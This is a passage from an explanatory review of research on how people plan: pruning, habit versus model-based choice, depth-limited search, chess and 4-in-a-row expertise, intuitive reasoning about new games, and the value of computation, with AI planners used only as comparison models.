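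Huys and colleagues explain this with a stored value. The box before the big win had usually led to something good, so it attracted players even when it couldn't help them. The model fitted best with this attraction added, and it then rated the chosen option higher 91% of the time. Part of the improvement from 77% therefore comes from stored values rather than pruning. The researchers fitted the model to the same choices it was meant to explain, so it would probably do a little worse with new players.

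Even so, the players, who had only just learned the game, seem to have worked out most of their moves by searching, though not thoroughly. A model that relied on habit alone predicted their choices far worse than one that looked ahead but sometimes stopped. This matters for the reply to the sceptics, which depends on people retrieving most of their plans.

### Splitting a sequence and reusing the pieces

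*Interplay of approximate planning strategies* (Huys, Lally and colleagues, 2015) reports a later experiment with the same kind of game, in which people also split a sequence into pieces and planned one piece at a time. A player could plan a route to the 140-pence win, a natural subgoal, and then plan again from there. Planning five moves at once means comparing 32 sequences, but planning three moves and then two means comparing eight and then four. The way players split the game saved nearly as much effort as the best possible split would have.

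Daniel, Schuck and Niv (2015), in *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time*, discuss a five-move round in which pruning could make people miss the best sequence. That sequence collects the large win twice and loses 70 pence on each of the other three moves, for a total of 70 pence. The sequence people chose most often was worth 60 pence, the second-best total available. The best sequence starts with a large loss, so someone who prunes may reject it after one step. It also earns less than the popular sequence up to the first large win in each, which puts off anyone who plans only that far. But people weren't simply taking the quickest route to a large win, because the popular sequence took longer to reach one.

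Players also saved whole pieces and reused them. Computer scientists call this "memoization" (storing the result of a calculation to avoid repeating it). Different players came to favour different routes to the same subgoal, depending on their early experience of the game. If a player had no suitable piece for the current box, they tended to move one step and try to plan from there.

In the talk *Heuristics of Control*, Dayan (2015), one of the researchers, described these stored sequences as "arising from search". So when a player repeated a favourite route, they were retrieving something they had worked out earlier. Kambhampati's group similarly describes training reasoning models as compiling reasoning into retrieval.

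The game made splitting easy, since one win was much larger than everything else. Daniel and colleagues point out that finding the best way to divide a problem is very hard, and that people might not divide it so well without such an obvious marker. Some evidence suggests that people can divide a problem without a large reward. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between two equally long paths through a maze with a structure similar to the Tower of Hanoi. They preferred the path that crossed fewer boundaries between clusters of places. This suggests that they had divided the maze, though it doesn't show that the division helped them plan.

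### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the two-step task, the best-known experiment on whether people plan or rely on stored values. Model-based choice (simulating consequences) and model-free choice (relying on past results) often lead to the same decision, so the task creates situations in which they lead to different ones.

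Suppose a player chooses between left and right. Left leads to a green screen 70% of the time and a yellow one 30% of the time, and right does the reverse. On either screen, the player chooses again and may win a reward. The chances of winning change slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

Suppose the player goes left, lands on the yellow screen, which rarely happens after going left, and wins. A model-free player becomes more likely to go left again because going left led to a win, while a model-based player becomes more likely to go right because going right leads to the yellow screen more often. Researchers therefore look at how often people repeat their first choice after common and rare transitions.

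Daw and colleagues found signs of both kinds of choice. Activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in learning from rewards, also reflected both, in roughly the proportions that best explained people's choices, although the researchers had expected it to reflect only model-free learning. Later experiments have produced similar mixtures. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025), a study of people with alcohol use disorder, the average weight on model-based choice was 0.63, where 0 is purely model-free and 1 purely model-based. This is the weight at which a model that blends the two kinds of value fits best, not the percentage of the time that people planned.

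Kuperwajs and colleagues describe two challenges to the idea that people mix model-based and model-free strategies. Some researchers argue that a more sophisticated kind of model-free learning could produce choices that look model-based. Others argue that people who seem model-free may be planning from a mistaken idea of how the task works.

*The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women* describes an experiment that supports the second argument. The experiment explained the task through a story about magic carpets, which gave people a reason for every part of it, including the rare transitions. People given this story relied mainly on model-based choice. If better instructions remove most of the apparent habit, much of it probably came from confusion about the task.

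But people sometimes make model-free choices even when they know how the task works. *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* (2020) reports a version of the task in which the second picture stayed hidden until the player moved the cursor down the screen. Players in a hurry had a reason to move toward the side where they expected the picture to appear, so their movements revealed whether they knew where each choice led. Some people knew this but didn't use it to choose, so their choices alone would not have shown that they had the knowledge needed to plan.

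People may have had little reason to plan. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* shows that the standard task doesn't reward the extra effort, so the scores may understate how much people would plan if doing so earned them more reward. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018) shows that small changes to the task's design can also alter the pattern of choices that each method produces, so a pattern that indicates planning in one version may not do so in another.

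For these reasons, the two-step task is weak evidence that people mostly retrieve stored values, though it is better evidence that they can both retrieve and plan. The two methods are also hard to separate. Kuperwajs and colleagues point out that people may simulate possible choices when they receive a reward or while they rest, so the stored values behind a fast choice could come partly from earlier planning.

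### Planning a few steps, then using a stored value

The two-step task has too few steps to show whether people combine planning and stored values within a single decision. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, therefore added a third step to test the plan-until-habit scheme. If the planner simulates d moves, then:

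*value of a choice = simulated rewards from the first d moves + stored value of continuing from there*

A driver crossing a city might work out how to reach the ring road and then rely on the memory that the ring road is usually quick. The driver acts from habit if d is zero, and plans the whole journey if d is large enough to cover it. The full formula also allows later rewards to count for less.

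In the experiment, a first choice led to one of two middle screens, and a second choice led to one of four final screens. Each choice had a common result (70%) and a rare one (30%). Only one final screen held a reward, which stayed there for about five rounds and then moved. A final screen that was a rare result from one middle screen was a common result from the other.

The three possible depths lead to different first choices in the round after a win:

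| Results of the two choices in the winning round | Habit only (d = 0) | One step, then stored value (d = 1) | Full planning (d = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common, rare | Repeat | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare, common | Repeat | Switch | Switch |
| Rare, rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

With d = 1, the player aims for the middle screen that led to the win, without considering how they got from there to the reward. With d = 2, the player aims for the final screen. After two rare results, for example, the easiest way back to that screen is to repeat the first choice and hope for two common results.

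Thirty students played, half with two seconds for each choice and half with 0.7 seconds. In both groups, the model that best explained the first choice was a mixture of planning depths d = 1 and d = 2, with no pure habit. Time pressure increased the weight on d = 1, so the hurried students planned less deeply but still planned. At the middle screen, where only one step remained, the weight on habit was 0.59 for the hurried group and 0.37 for the group with two seconds.

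These groups were small, and the hurried students also played more rounds (500 compared with 350), so practice could explain some of the difference. But Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a similar result from a fast game in which people traced a path through disks scrolling down a touchscreen. When resources were short, people looked fewer steps ahead or updated their plans less often, rather than calculating less precisely.

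Planning in 0.7 seconds may seem surprising. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, brain recordings suggest that deliberate, step-by-step simulation takes about 0.8 seconds per situation. But recordings have also picked up much faster sequences, with gaps of 0.04 to 0.2 seconds between steps. The hurried students may have used this faster process or done some of their planning between rounds.

Keramati and colleagues point out that pruning alone can't explain their results. Nobody won anything before the last screen, so a player who stopped planning after one step and counted the rest as zero would have had no reason to prefer either first choice. Huys and colleagues, however, had tried replacing pruned branches with stored values, and it didn't improve their model.

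The difference between the games may explain this. In the London game, a box could be excellent with two moves left and useless with one, so its average value was a poor guide. In the three-step game, a middle screen always had the same number of steps after it. It would make sense for people to rely more on stored values when those values are more reliable, but neither experiment tested this directly. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (2019) proposes a model that uses stored values for unexplored branches and simulates further only where that is likely to help, though people may not stop at the best point.

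### Actions that never come to mind

Stored values may also affect planning before any simulation starts, by determining which actions a person thinks of. Zhang, Langenkamp and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Similar failures of consideration arise in human and machine planning*, using a computer game set in a train yard. Players had five moves to push cargo onto targets and keep a train from hitting it. High-value cargo was worth two points and low-value cargo one.

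In training, players learned that flipping a switch to turn the train away from cargo was often useful. Pushing cargo in front of the train only lost points. They then met two new kinds of problem that required sacrificing low-value cargo to save high-value cargo. The solution was to switch the train towards the low-value cargo in one kind, and to push that cargo into the train's path in the other.

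People solved 94.5% of the switching problems but only 62.5% of the pushing ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that many players didn't think of pushing. After solving one pushing problem, players were about 13% more likely to solve later ones, as if they had suddenly seen the trick. Solving a first switching problem had no such effect. Time also mattered more for pushing. In a second experiment, players who had to finish within seven seconds solved 37% of the pushing problems, while those who had to wait seven seconds before starting solved 60%. For switching, the figures were 84% and 96%. If players had thought of pushing but disliked it, extra time shouldn't have helped so much.

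The researchers compared people with a program similar to AlphaGo. A neural network, trained on 200,000 problems, quickly estimates how good each action is. The program then simulates sequences of actions, starting with those the network favours. The program also struggled most with pushing, especially when it could run only a few simulations. Without the network, it improved at about the same rate on every kind of problem, so pushing wasn't inherently harder to find.

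This combination explained people's choices better than the network or the simulations alone. Simulation alone explained them much better than the network alone, which suggests that stored values guided people's planning more than they replaced it. But the model's resemblance to human planning is limited, because the best-fitting version ran about 6,400 simulations per problem and people don't imagine thousands of sequences in a few seconds.

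The experiments are also less clear about where people's stored values came from. In a third experiment, where everyone was under time pressure, some players went without the training. They solved 53% of the switching problems and 16% of the pushing ones, compared with 66% and 17% for trained players. Training helped with switching, as Zhang and colleagues had predicted, but most of the gap between switching and pushing was present without it. Players may have learned before the experiment that pushing things in front of trains is bad, as most people have.

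### Simulating or matching patterns

The experimenters taught people simple rules for the London game and the train yard. In *Model-based simulation vs Model-free pattern matching*, Zoroufi, Gothoskar and colleagues (2026) studied a more natural task, looking for a hidden object. People searched virtual scenes where other objects blocked their view, and the researchers recorded which of these objects they moved first.

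The study compared people's choices with two kinds of program. The simulating programs build a three-dimensional model of the scene from a picture, generate possible locations for the object, and move whatever is most likely to be hiding it. The pattern-matching programs are neural networks that go straight from the picture to a choice. The best simulating program explained 33% of the variation in people's choices. Even a perfect model could explain only about 45%, because people's choices were not fully consistent. OpenAI's GPT-5, one of the neural networks, explained 7%.

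This is good evidence against those particular pattern matchers, but a network with more humanlike experience of cupboards and cluttered desks might predict people better. A program can also predict which object people move without following the same steps. And choosing what to move first is a single decision, so people could simulate where the object might be without planning further moves.

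## Pattern recognition and look-ahead in board games

Psychologists have long argued about the roles of pattern matching and simulation in chess. A master might beat an ordinary player by seeing more moves ahead, or by knowing what to do because the position resembles earlier ones. If recognition explains most of the difference, then the most skilled planning is largely retrieval, which would support the reply to the sceptics.

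### What chess masters remember

In 1946 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot proposed that strong players build a tree of possible moves by *iterative deepening*, which means looking a short way ahead, then going back to the start and looking further. He set up positions and asked players to think aloud as they chose a move. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, he found no differences between stronger and weaker players, although some other accounts of his work say that experts considered fewer moves in more detail. As in the errands experiment, what people said aloud may have left out some of their search.

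De Groot then asked players to memorise a position and rebuild it, and the stronger players placed more pieces correctly. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the experiment to test whether stronger players simply had better memories. They used some positions from real games and others with the pieces scattered at random, often in ways the rules don't allow. Experts remembered the real positions much better than novices did, but were no better on the random ones.

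Chase and Simon concluded that experts remember a position as a set of *chunks*, here meaning small familiar patterns of pieces rather than sequences of moves. For example, a master could remember a castled king, the three pawns in front of it and the rook beside it as a single chunk, while a beginner sees five separate pieces. Chunks let a master hold more of the board in limited working memory.

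The results of the memory test are strong evidence that masters have a large store of chess patterns, but they aren't evidence that masters choose moves by recognising those patterns, because nobody in the test had to choose a move. The experiments on scripts had the same limitation.

### Recognising more or searching deeper

Researchers have disagreed about the explanation ever since. Recognition is supported by studies that found no difference in how experts and novices search, and by experiments on eye movements and visual search that found advantages specific to chess. Other studies did find differences in how experts and novices search, which supports the search explanation.

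Some researchers tried to separate recognition from search by interfering with search. Recognition is fast and search is slow, so time pressure should impair search more. Counting backwards while choosing a move should do the same, because it occupies the working memory that players need to imagine moves. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that both conditions affected experts more than novices, the opposite of what we would expect if experts relied mainly on recognition.

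This is compatible with masters playing well at speed, since a master may lose more strength than a novice when hurried and still win easily. One weakness of the interference experiments is that novices' moves are often poor to begin with and have less room to get worse, so experts might suffer more even if they searched no more than novices did. Another is that counting backwards may disrupt recognition as well as search.

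A compromise view is that novices become experts mainly by searching better, and experts become grandmasters mainly by recognizing patterns better. This is plausible but difficult to test in chess. Measuring a player's search depth from their moves alone requires a model that predicts those moves step by step, and nobody has built one that does this well for individual chess players.

### A game simple enough to model

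In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used 4-in-a-row, which is simpler than chess but still rewards looking ahead. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row in any direction wins. The game has far too many positions to search exhaustively. It was also new to the participants, so the researchers could watch them improve.

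Their model of a player has a way of judging positions and a way of searching. It judges a position by counting patterns:

*value of a position = closeness to the centre + weighted count of one's own patterns − weighted count of the opponent's patterns + random noise*

The model uses four kinds of pattern: two adjacent pieces with room to extend to four, two separated pieces on a line with the other two squares empty, three pieces on a line with the fourth square empty, and a completed four. Each kind has its own weight, which can differ from person to person. The model also scales the weights according to whose turn it is, because the player about to move can complete their own three and win immediately, but can still block the other player's three.

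The model uses *best-first search*, which always extends the sequence of moves that currently looks best for both players. It starts from the current position and estimates the value of the position after each move. For example, if Black has two reasonable moves, worth 2.3 and 1.8 to Black, the model explores the move worth 2.3 first. It considers three replies by White, which lead to positions worth 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2 to Black. White would choose the reply worth 0.3, so the model lowers the value of Black's move to 0.3 and explores the other move, which is now worth more.

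The model prunes any move that looks much worse than the best alternative, and after each round of search it has a fixed chance of stopping. Before each decision, it also randomly selects some patterns to ignore throughout that search. As a result, it sometimes fails to complete a row of four when one move would do so, as people do.

### Predicting moves, pauses and glances

The researchers fitted the model's ten settings to each person's choices and tested it in several ways.

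| What the model had to predict | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in games between people | 40 | 41% correct |
| Choices between two moves in difficult positions | 40 | 59% correct (50% by guessing) |
| Ratings of the chance of winning in difficult positions | the same 40 | correlation of 0.38 |
| Thinking time in games between people | the 40 from the first row | correlation of 0.35 |
| Which empty squares people looked at | 10 | correlation of 0.54 |

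Predicting 41% of moves correctly is impressive when a player usually has dozens of empty squares to choose from. The researchers tested the model on moves they hadn't used to fit it, so it hadn't simply adapted to those moves. In another test, 30 people who knew the game watched 180 short clips and judged whether people or copies of the model were playing. They were right only 55% of the time.

The researchers fitted the model only to people's choices, so the thinking times and eye movements test it on data it wasn't fitted to. If people merely recognised good moves, we would have less reason to expect them to take longer when the model's search took longer, or to look at squares that come up only several moves into the search. Squares up to seven moves deep in the model's search helped to predict where people looked. But people can look at a square without imagining a move there, and the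 correlations leave much of their behaviour unexplained.

Van Opheusden and colleagues also compared the model with 22 alternatives. A model predicted people's choices well only if it evaluated positions by their patterns, searched a tree and sometimes overlooked things. Versions that looked only one move ahead predicted those choices less well. In one position from a real game, a player looking one move ahead would choose a losing move, and finding the better move required following a forced sequence of ten moves.

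The comparison supports this general kind of model more than the details of the main model. Several models performed similarly, and the researchers chose the main one as a simple representative of the group. People may therefore decide which branch to explore next by some method other than best-first search.

### What practice changed

In the main experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents over five sessions. Their playing strength rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale, which chess organisations use to rate players. A player rated 90 points above an opponent can expect to score about 63%, counting draws as half a win.

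The researchers used the model to work out where the improvement came from:

| Source of the change | Elo points |
|---|---|
| Deeper planning | +36 |
| Fewer overlooked patterns | +46 |
| Weights given to the patterns | −7 |
| Not explained by these three | about +15 |

The first two estimates have standard errors of 11 and 12 points, so they don't show that overlooking less mattered more than planning further ahead. Over the five sessions, the estimated depth rose by about one *ply* (a move by one player) even though people played slightly faster, so more thinking time doesn't explain the increase.

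This result partly supports both sides of the chess dispute. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, discusses whether expertise comes mostly from pattern recognition or from look-ahead search, and emphasises that players searched more deeply as they improved. But players also got better at noticing patterns they used to miss, which is a form of recognition and accounted for at least as much of their improvement as deeper search did.

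The researchers then looked at 1,000 users of a mobile app who had played at least 100 games each, drawn from a set of more than a million users. These players also improved by about 90 Elo points, planned almost one ply further and overlooked fewer patterns. Unlike the people in the laboratory, they also got better at judging how much each pattern was worth, perhaps because they had started out worse at it. The sample includes only people who enjoyed the game enough to play it 100 times, so it may overstate how much a typical user would improve.

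Another experiment casts some doubt on how much deeper search alone helps. Thirty people played with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Their estimated depth rose by about 0.6 of a ply from the shortest limit to the longest, as it should if it measures how much people think, but they didn't play better with more time. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns with 20 seconds, which cancelled out the benefit of searching deeper. The researchers offer this only as a possible explanation, and it isn't obvious why more time should make people less attentive.

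### What a depth of five means

The model fits individual players best with a planning depth of four to six plies. A depth of five covers three of the player's own moves and two of the opponent's replies. This is deeper than most players said they planned or earlier studies had found.

Van Opheusden and colleagues warn against taking the depth figure literally. The model adds a little random error each time it judges a position, and the errors build up along a branch. In effect, it plans the first few moves definitely and the later ones only loosely. A person with a depth of five might be sure of their next move, have a good idea of the opponent's reply, and after that expect little more than a promising group of pieces on the left.

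The model also stops searching at random points, so it often continues long after its decision could change. People seem to stop more sensibly. Adding a rule to stop once the choice was unlikely to change lowered the estimated depth. The estimate still increased with practice under a range of such rules, so the increase is much more trustworthy than the absolute depth.

### How recognition helps search

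The researchers also adapted Chase and Simon's memory test. They showed 96 positions for ten seconds each to 19 people who had completed the five sessions and 19 who had never played. Half the positions came from real games, and a computer generated the other half. The newcomers thought they were memorising patterns of circles and squares.

The experienced players missed fewer pieces and got fewer colours wrong than the newcomers, though they added slightly more pieces that hadn't been there. They also spent longer rebuilding the boards, which might explain some of their accuracy. But even when they took no longer, they were better at rebuilding the patterns that matter in the game. In one position with three in a row along the bottom, 16 of the 19 experienced players rebuilt the row correctly, compared with 8 of the 19 newcomers.

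Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that practice makes these patterns stand out more, so a player can judge more positions in the same time and search further. This would explain why people planned more deeply while playing faster. The experiment doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't train recognition separately and then measure search. Still, the idea would resolve much of the chess dispute, because better recognition would be one cause of deeper search rather than an alternative to it.

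Search usually has to stop well before the end of the game, so the player needs some idea of how good the last imagined position is. In the model, this estimate comes from the weighted patterns, which work as a stored value, as in the plan-until-habit scheme.

A chess or 4-in-a-row player can rely on memory for every move without retrieving a single plan. The player remembers that certain kinds of positions tend to be good, but the sequence of moves that leads to one may be completely new. This weakens the argument that people mostly retrieve their plans when the evidence for it is that experts recognise patterns.

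### Playing a game for the first time

Even the beginners in the 4-in-a-row experiments played many games. Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games*, studied how people reason about a game they have never played. They observed that someone who has just heard the rules can often tell whether a game is likely to be fair or fun, and proposed that people do this by imagining a little gameplay, with almost no look-ahead.

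The group developed this idea into a model called the Intuitive Gamer and tested it with more than 1,000 people and 121 games, nearly all of them new to the players. The games were variations on tic-tac-toe that differed in board size and in the number of pieces needed in a row, from two to ten. Some counted only diagonal lines, some gave the second player two moves on their first turn, and in some the first person to complete a row lost.

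The Intuitive Gamer chooses a move by considering every empty square and giving it a value:

*value of a move = 2^a + 2^b + 2^c*

- *a* is the length of the longest unbroken line of the player's own pieces that the move would create, counting only lines that could still become a winning row. A winning move gets an extra 1.
- *b* is the length of the line the opponent could create by moving to the same square, minus one half. The model doesn't subtract the half if the move blocks an immediate win.
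- *c* is 1 in the centre of the board and falls to 0 at the squares furthest from it.

Suppose the players need four in a row. Turning a line of two into three adds 2^3, or 8, to a move's value, while preventing the opponent from doing the same adds 2^2.5, or about 5.7. Completing a row of four adds 2^5, or 32, and being near the centre adds at most 2. The model usually picks a move with a high value but sometimes a slightly worse one. A move's value includes how useful the square would be to the opponent, but the model doesn't otherwise account for how the opponent might reply.

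To evaluate a whole game, the model plays about six games against itself in this way and counts the wins, losses and draws. Each game runs to the end, so the model simulates many moves in a row. But it doesn't search the game tree, because it never goes back to compare what would have happened if a player had moved differently.

### How well one step explains beginners

In one experiment, 238 people read the rules of unfamiliar games and estimated the chances of a first-player win and of a draw. They had to think about each game for at least a minute, and could try out moves on an empty board. The researchers combined each person's answers into one estimate of how much the game favoured the first player, and compared the averages with several models.

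| Model | Variation in people's estimates explained |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 48% |
| Intuitive Gamer | 81% |
| Monte Carlo tree search, which averages many simulated games | 60% |
| Tree search about five plies deep | 66% |
| The most any model could be expected to explain | 82% |

The Intuitive Gamer fit people's responses about as well as a model can. It fit less well when it looked about three moves ahead, and also when it always chose the highest-valued move. A version that also considered a game's length, its balance and the advantage of sensible play over random play predicted how much fun another 246 people expected each game to be.

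For the 78 games where the result of perfect play could be calculated or approximated, that result explained 62% of the variation in people's estimates. A few quick simulations therefore gave people a fair idea of a game they had never played, but when they were wrong, their estimates were closer to a shallow player's than to the truth.

Judging a game differs from playing it, so 302 other people played against each other in five unfamiliar games, once each, and in tic-tac-toe. Over nearly 9,900 moves, the Intuitive Gamer predicted people's choices better than the deeper search or random play. It was the best of the three models for 37 of the 41 games. The exceptions included tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and some games in which completing a row meant losing. The Intuitive Gamer accounted for more than half of the moves made by 243 of the 302 players.

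The deeper model's worse predictions weren't necessarily due to its depth, because it also judged positions differently, taking in the whole board. It was also at some disadvantage because the researchers set its depth from experienced 4-in-a-row players instead of fitting it to the newcomers. Towards the end of a game, when there are fewer moves to consider, deeper versions did about as well as the Intuitive Gamer.

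The players also had little reason to think hard. A win earned them 50 cents, and they would never play the same game again. In the Tower of Hanoi, a delay of only a few seconds made students plan much better. First-time players might have looked further ahead for a larger prize, so the results show what beginners normally do rather than the most they can do.

### From the first game to the hundredth

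The two models seem inconsistent about how far ahead beginners plan. The Intuitive Gamer looks one step ahead, while the 4-in-a-row model estimates that people plan about five plies ahead in their first session. Part of the difference is due to measurement, since the 4-in-a-row model keeps searching after its choice of move is effectively settled. People may also change a good deal during the first session, which included around 20 games.

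Fukai (2026), in *Guo ら*, summarises a study by Yingying Guo and colleagues in which 32 students played 709 games in all, each learning one of three competitive games. Within about ten games, most had shifted from taking the largest immediate gain to making moves that paid off later. On the study's measures of skill, 29 of the 32 improved. Four AI agents designed to learn from their own games also improved, but only briefly and unevenly.

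Together, these experiments suggest that people begin a new game with a general sense of what helps, such as making lines and blocking them, and look barely past the next move. With practice they notice more and look further ahead. This conflicts with Newell's view that people search less as a problem becomes familiar, and with the fire commanders' reports of simply knowing what to do. One reason may be that an opponent keeps producing new positions, so a player can't repeat a winning sequence the way a cook repeats the steps of a familiar dish.

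Nobody has used a single model to follow the same people from their first game to mastery, and a hundred games of 4-in-a-row is far less practice than the years of study behind a chess title. Unlike three in a row, many chess patterns wouldn't occur to a newcomer. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect recognition to contribute more to expertise in games with such patterns. The compromise about grandmasters could therefore still be right.

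### Networks that predict human moves

Neural networks can also predict people's moves without a built-in theory of how people think. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe Maia, a chess program trained on human games, which imitates players of different strengths, including their mistakes. In 4-in-a-row, researchers have trained a network to predict people's moves, then looked for positions where it does better than the search model to find out what that model lacks. They found, for example, that people have habits in the opening and play the endgame differently from the model.

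Some newer networks are transformers, the type of network behind language models. Some chess transformers receive only the moves so far and predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. Others receive the board position, and the best of these match human moves more often than earlier programs did.

Such predictions are consistent with people searching. A network trained on enough games could learn which moves people tend to arrive at by searching, and predict them without searching itself. It could also have learned something like look-ahead internally, and we couldn't tell which from its accuracy. The 4-in-a-row model is easier to interpret because its search also predicts how long people think and where they look.

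## Deciding how much to plan and what to leave out

Nobody can follow every branch of a large tree, so a planner has to choose which branches to examine and when to stop. The 4-in-a-row model stops at random, but people seem to stop once more thought is unlikely to change their move. AI researchers faced this problem early because their programs also had limited time, and psychologists have borrowed their formulation, in which thinking is worthwhile only if it's likely to improve the choice by enough to outweigh the time it takes.

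### What a moment's thought is worth

The *value of a computation* is the expected improvement in a choice minus the cost of the thinking. Suppose a traveller can take route A, which is worth 10 points, or route B, which is worth 17 if a bridge is open and 5 if it's closed. Both are equally likely. Someone who chooses now should take B, which is worth 11 on average. Someone who checks the bridge first can take B when it's open and A when it's closed:

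*expected value after checking = 0.5 × 17 + 0.5 × 10 = 13.5*

Checking improves the expected result by 2.5 points, so it pays if it costs less than that.

Checking helps only when the bridge is closed, because that is the only time it changes the traveller's choice. If B were worth either 10.5 or 11.5, it would still be worth 11 on average, but the traveller would take it either way, so checking would gain nothing. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a reason to think harder.

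The value of thinking now also depends on how much thinking one can do later. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) gives the example of a chess player short of time who ignores a complicated move because she may not be able to work all of it out.

For the same reason, a useful thought can look useless on its own. Suppose route A is worth 13 points, and route B has two stretches of road, each worth 0 or 8 with equal chance. B is worth 8 on average, so a traveller would choose A without checking. Checking one stretch can't change that choice, since even a good result only raises B's average to 12, so a traveller who judged each check by its immediate benefit would never start. But if the traveller also checks the second stretch whenever the first is good, there is a one in four chance of finding that B is worth 16, which is 3 more than A. The average gain is 0.75 points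 for an average of 1.5 checks, so this plan is worthwhile if each check subtracts less than 0.5 points.

### Planning what to think about

A planner may therefore have to look ahead even when deciding what to think about. *Metareasoning* means deciding how much to think, and about what. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out a theory of it in 1991, and later researchers have treated it as a planning problem in its own right. In the ordinary problem, the planner moves between situations in the world. In the problem about thinking, a "situation" is what the planner knows so far, and a "move" is either to examine one more possible future or to stop and act. When the planner stops, they carry out the plan that looks best:

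*score = expected value of the best plan known at the end − cost of one examination × number of examinations*

A planner who maximises this score on average is *resource-rational*, meaning they make the best use of their limited time, memory and attention. They will sometimes miss the best route because finding it would have taken more time and effort than it was worth.

A strategy for thinking can't be a fixed list of things to examine, because what the planner finds affects what is worth examining next. For example, if the first step along one branch turns out to be a large loss, it may be better to look elsewhere. Some heuristics for human planning, such as looking a fixed number of steps ahead or dropping a branch after a loss, may work well in some problems and poorly in others. The theory can show which problems suit each heuristic.

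### Making planning visible with mouse clicks

This is difficult to test on people because nobody can see which futures they imagine, and several ways of searching can lead to the same choice. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder, 2021) describes a method that the psychologist Frederick Callaway and colleagues introduced in 2017. Players see a map of circles joined by arrows, and each circle hides a gain or a loss. They can click on circles to reveal these values before choosing a route, and the clicks stand in for steps of mental search.

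Callaway's group reported four experiments with this method in 2022. In the first, 95 people each guided a cartoon spider through 25 webs. Every route took three moves, and each of the 16 circles held −10, −5, 5 or 10 points with equal probability. Players could click on a circle to reveal its points, but only if it was next to the start or to a circle they had already revealed, so they had to search forwards. They had to wait three seconds after each click. There were eight routes but more than 2.7 billion possible sequences of clicks, so the clicks showed much more about how people planned than the final choice did.

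The players did well, earning on average 0.92 points per round less than the best possible strategy with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking. They mostly used best-first search, clicking 81.5% of the time on a route that currently looked best, compared with 51.7% for random clicking.

The optimal strategy also favours the leading route, but less so when the penalty for clicking is low. A high penalty makes it sensible to settle for a fairly good route, and the current leader is the most likely candidate. When the penalty is low, it makes sense to keep looking for an exceptional route, and an unexplored route is more likely to be exceptional than one already known to be fairly good. Consistent with this, people who clicked more followed the leading route less consistently.

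Players also tended to stop planning when the best route was much better than the next best, but the size of this gap affected them less than it affected the optimal model. Overall, the optimal model predicted the clicks better than any of 48 models built from standard search orders and rules for stopping or pruning. For individual players, the optimal model was best for 45, some version of best-first search for 41, and another model for nine.

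The second experiment tested whether people change their strategy when the problem changes. The 298 players chose between four routes of five steps each, with no further choices along the way. The researchers told them where large gains and losses could be, which determined the best search order:

| Where large gains and losses could be | Search order close to the best |
|---|---|
| On the first circle of each route | Breadth-first: check the first circle of every route |
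| Anywhere | Best-first: continue along the route that looks best |
| On the last circle of each route | Depth-first: follow one route to its end, then try another |

In each case, people's clicks were closer to the suitable order than to the other two. When the large values were at the end, people kept clicking past small early losses to see them. In the pruning game, people tended to stop at a loss even when this cost them money. The two results are compatible because the early losses in the clicking task were only one point.

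In the third experiment, 291 players could click on any circle at any time. When the largest values were at the end of the routes, people usually looked there first and worked backwards. When large values were equally likely everywhere, they preferred to start at the beginning, although this had no advantage. In that condition, 92.4% of their clicks were on circles that came directly after one they already knew, compared with 75.5% of the optimal model's.

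This preference for thinking in the order of travel hurt the players' performance very little, and it would help in ordinary life, where people often have to imagine one step to discover what they could do next. But it doesn't follow from the optimal model, so the researchers had to add it to predict people's clicks well.

The fourth experiment replaced the spider with a road trip. Ninety-three people planned cheap routes between cities on an island and had to type in a city's name to see the price of its hotel. The optimal model predicted people's behavior best only when the preference for forward order was added, and breadth-first search did better without it. People departed from forward order in 7.2% of their searches, and were more likely to do so when departing from it was more useful.

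Across the four experiments, the optimal model beat the combinations of heuristics in seven of eight conditions, counting the version with the forward preference. This is strong evidence that people adapt how they search, at least after some practice with clear feedback. It doesn't show that they search this well in their heads, because the screen kept every revealed value visible and the rules made people examine one thing at a time. Each round also hid new values, so players had to search and could retrieve little from memory except a general strategy. The experiments therefore don't show how often people search when they don't have to.

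### When chess players stop to think

Chess clocks record how long players think. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12.5 million games on the website Lichess to find out whether people think longer when thinking helps more (*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*).

They measured the benefit of thinking with the chess program Stockfish. For each position, they compared the move it prefers after looking one ply ahead with the best move it finds after searching about 15 plies:

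*benefit of thinking = chance of winning after the deep-search move − chance of winning after the shallow-search move*

The deep search provided both estimates. In one position, for example, taking a pawn with the queen looks good at first but lets White sacrifice a rook and force checkmate. A deeper search finds a move that prevents this, so thinking has a large benefit. In another position, both searches choose the same move, so the benefit is zero.

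Players thought longer when the benefit of thinking was larger, at all 11 time limits. In ten-minute games, they took about 6.7 seconds longer when thinking could improve their chance of winning by 40 percentage points than when it couldn't improve their chance. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. Both differences are a little over 1% of a player's starting time. Stronger players adjusted their thinking time more to the benefit, although the effect of skill was modest.

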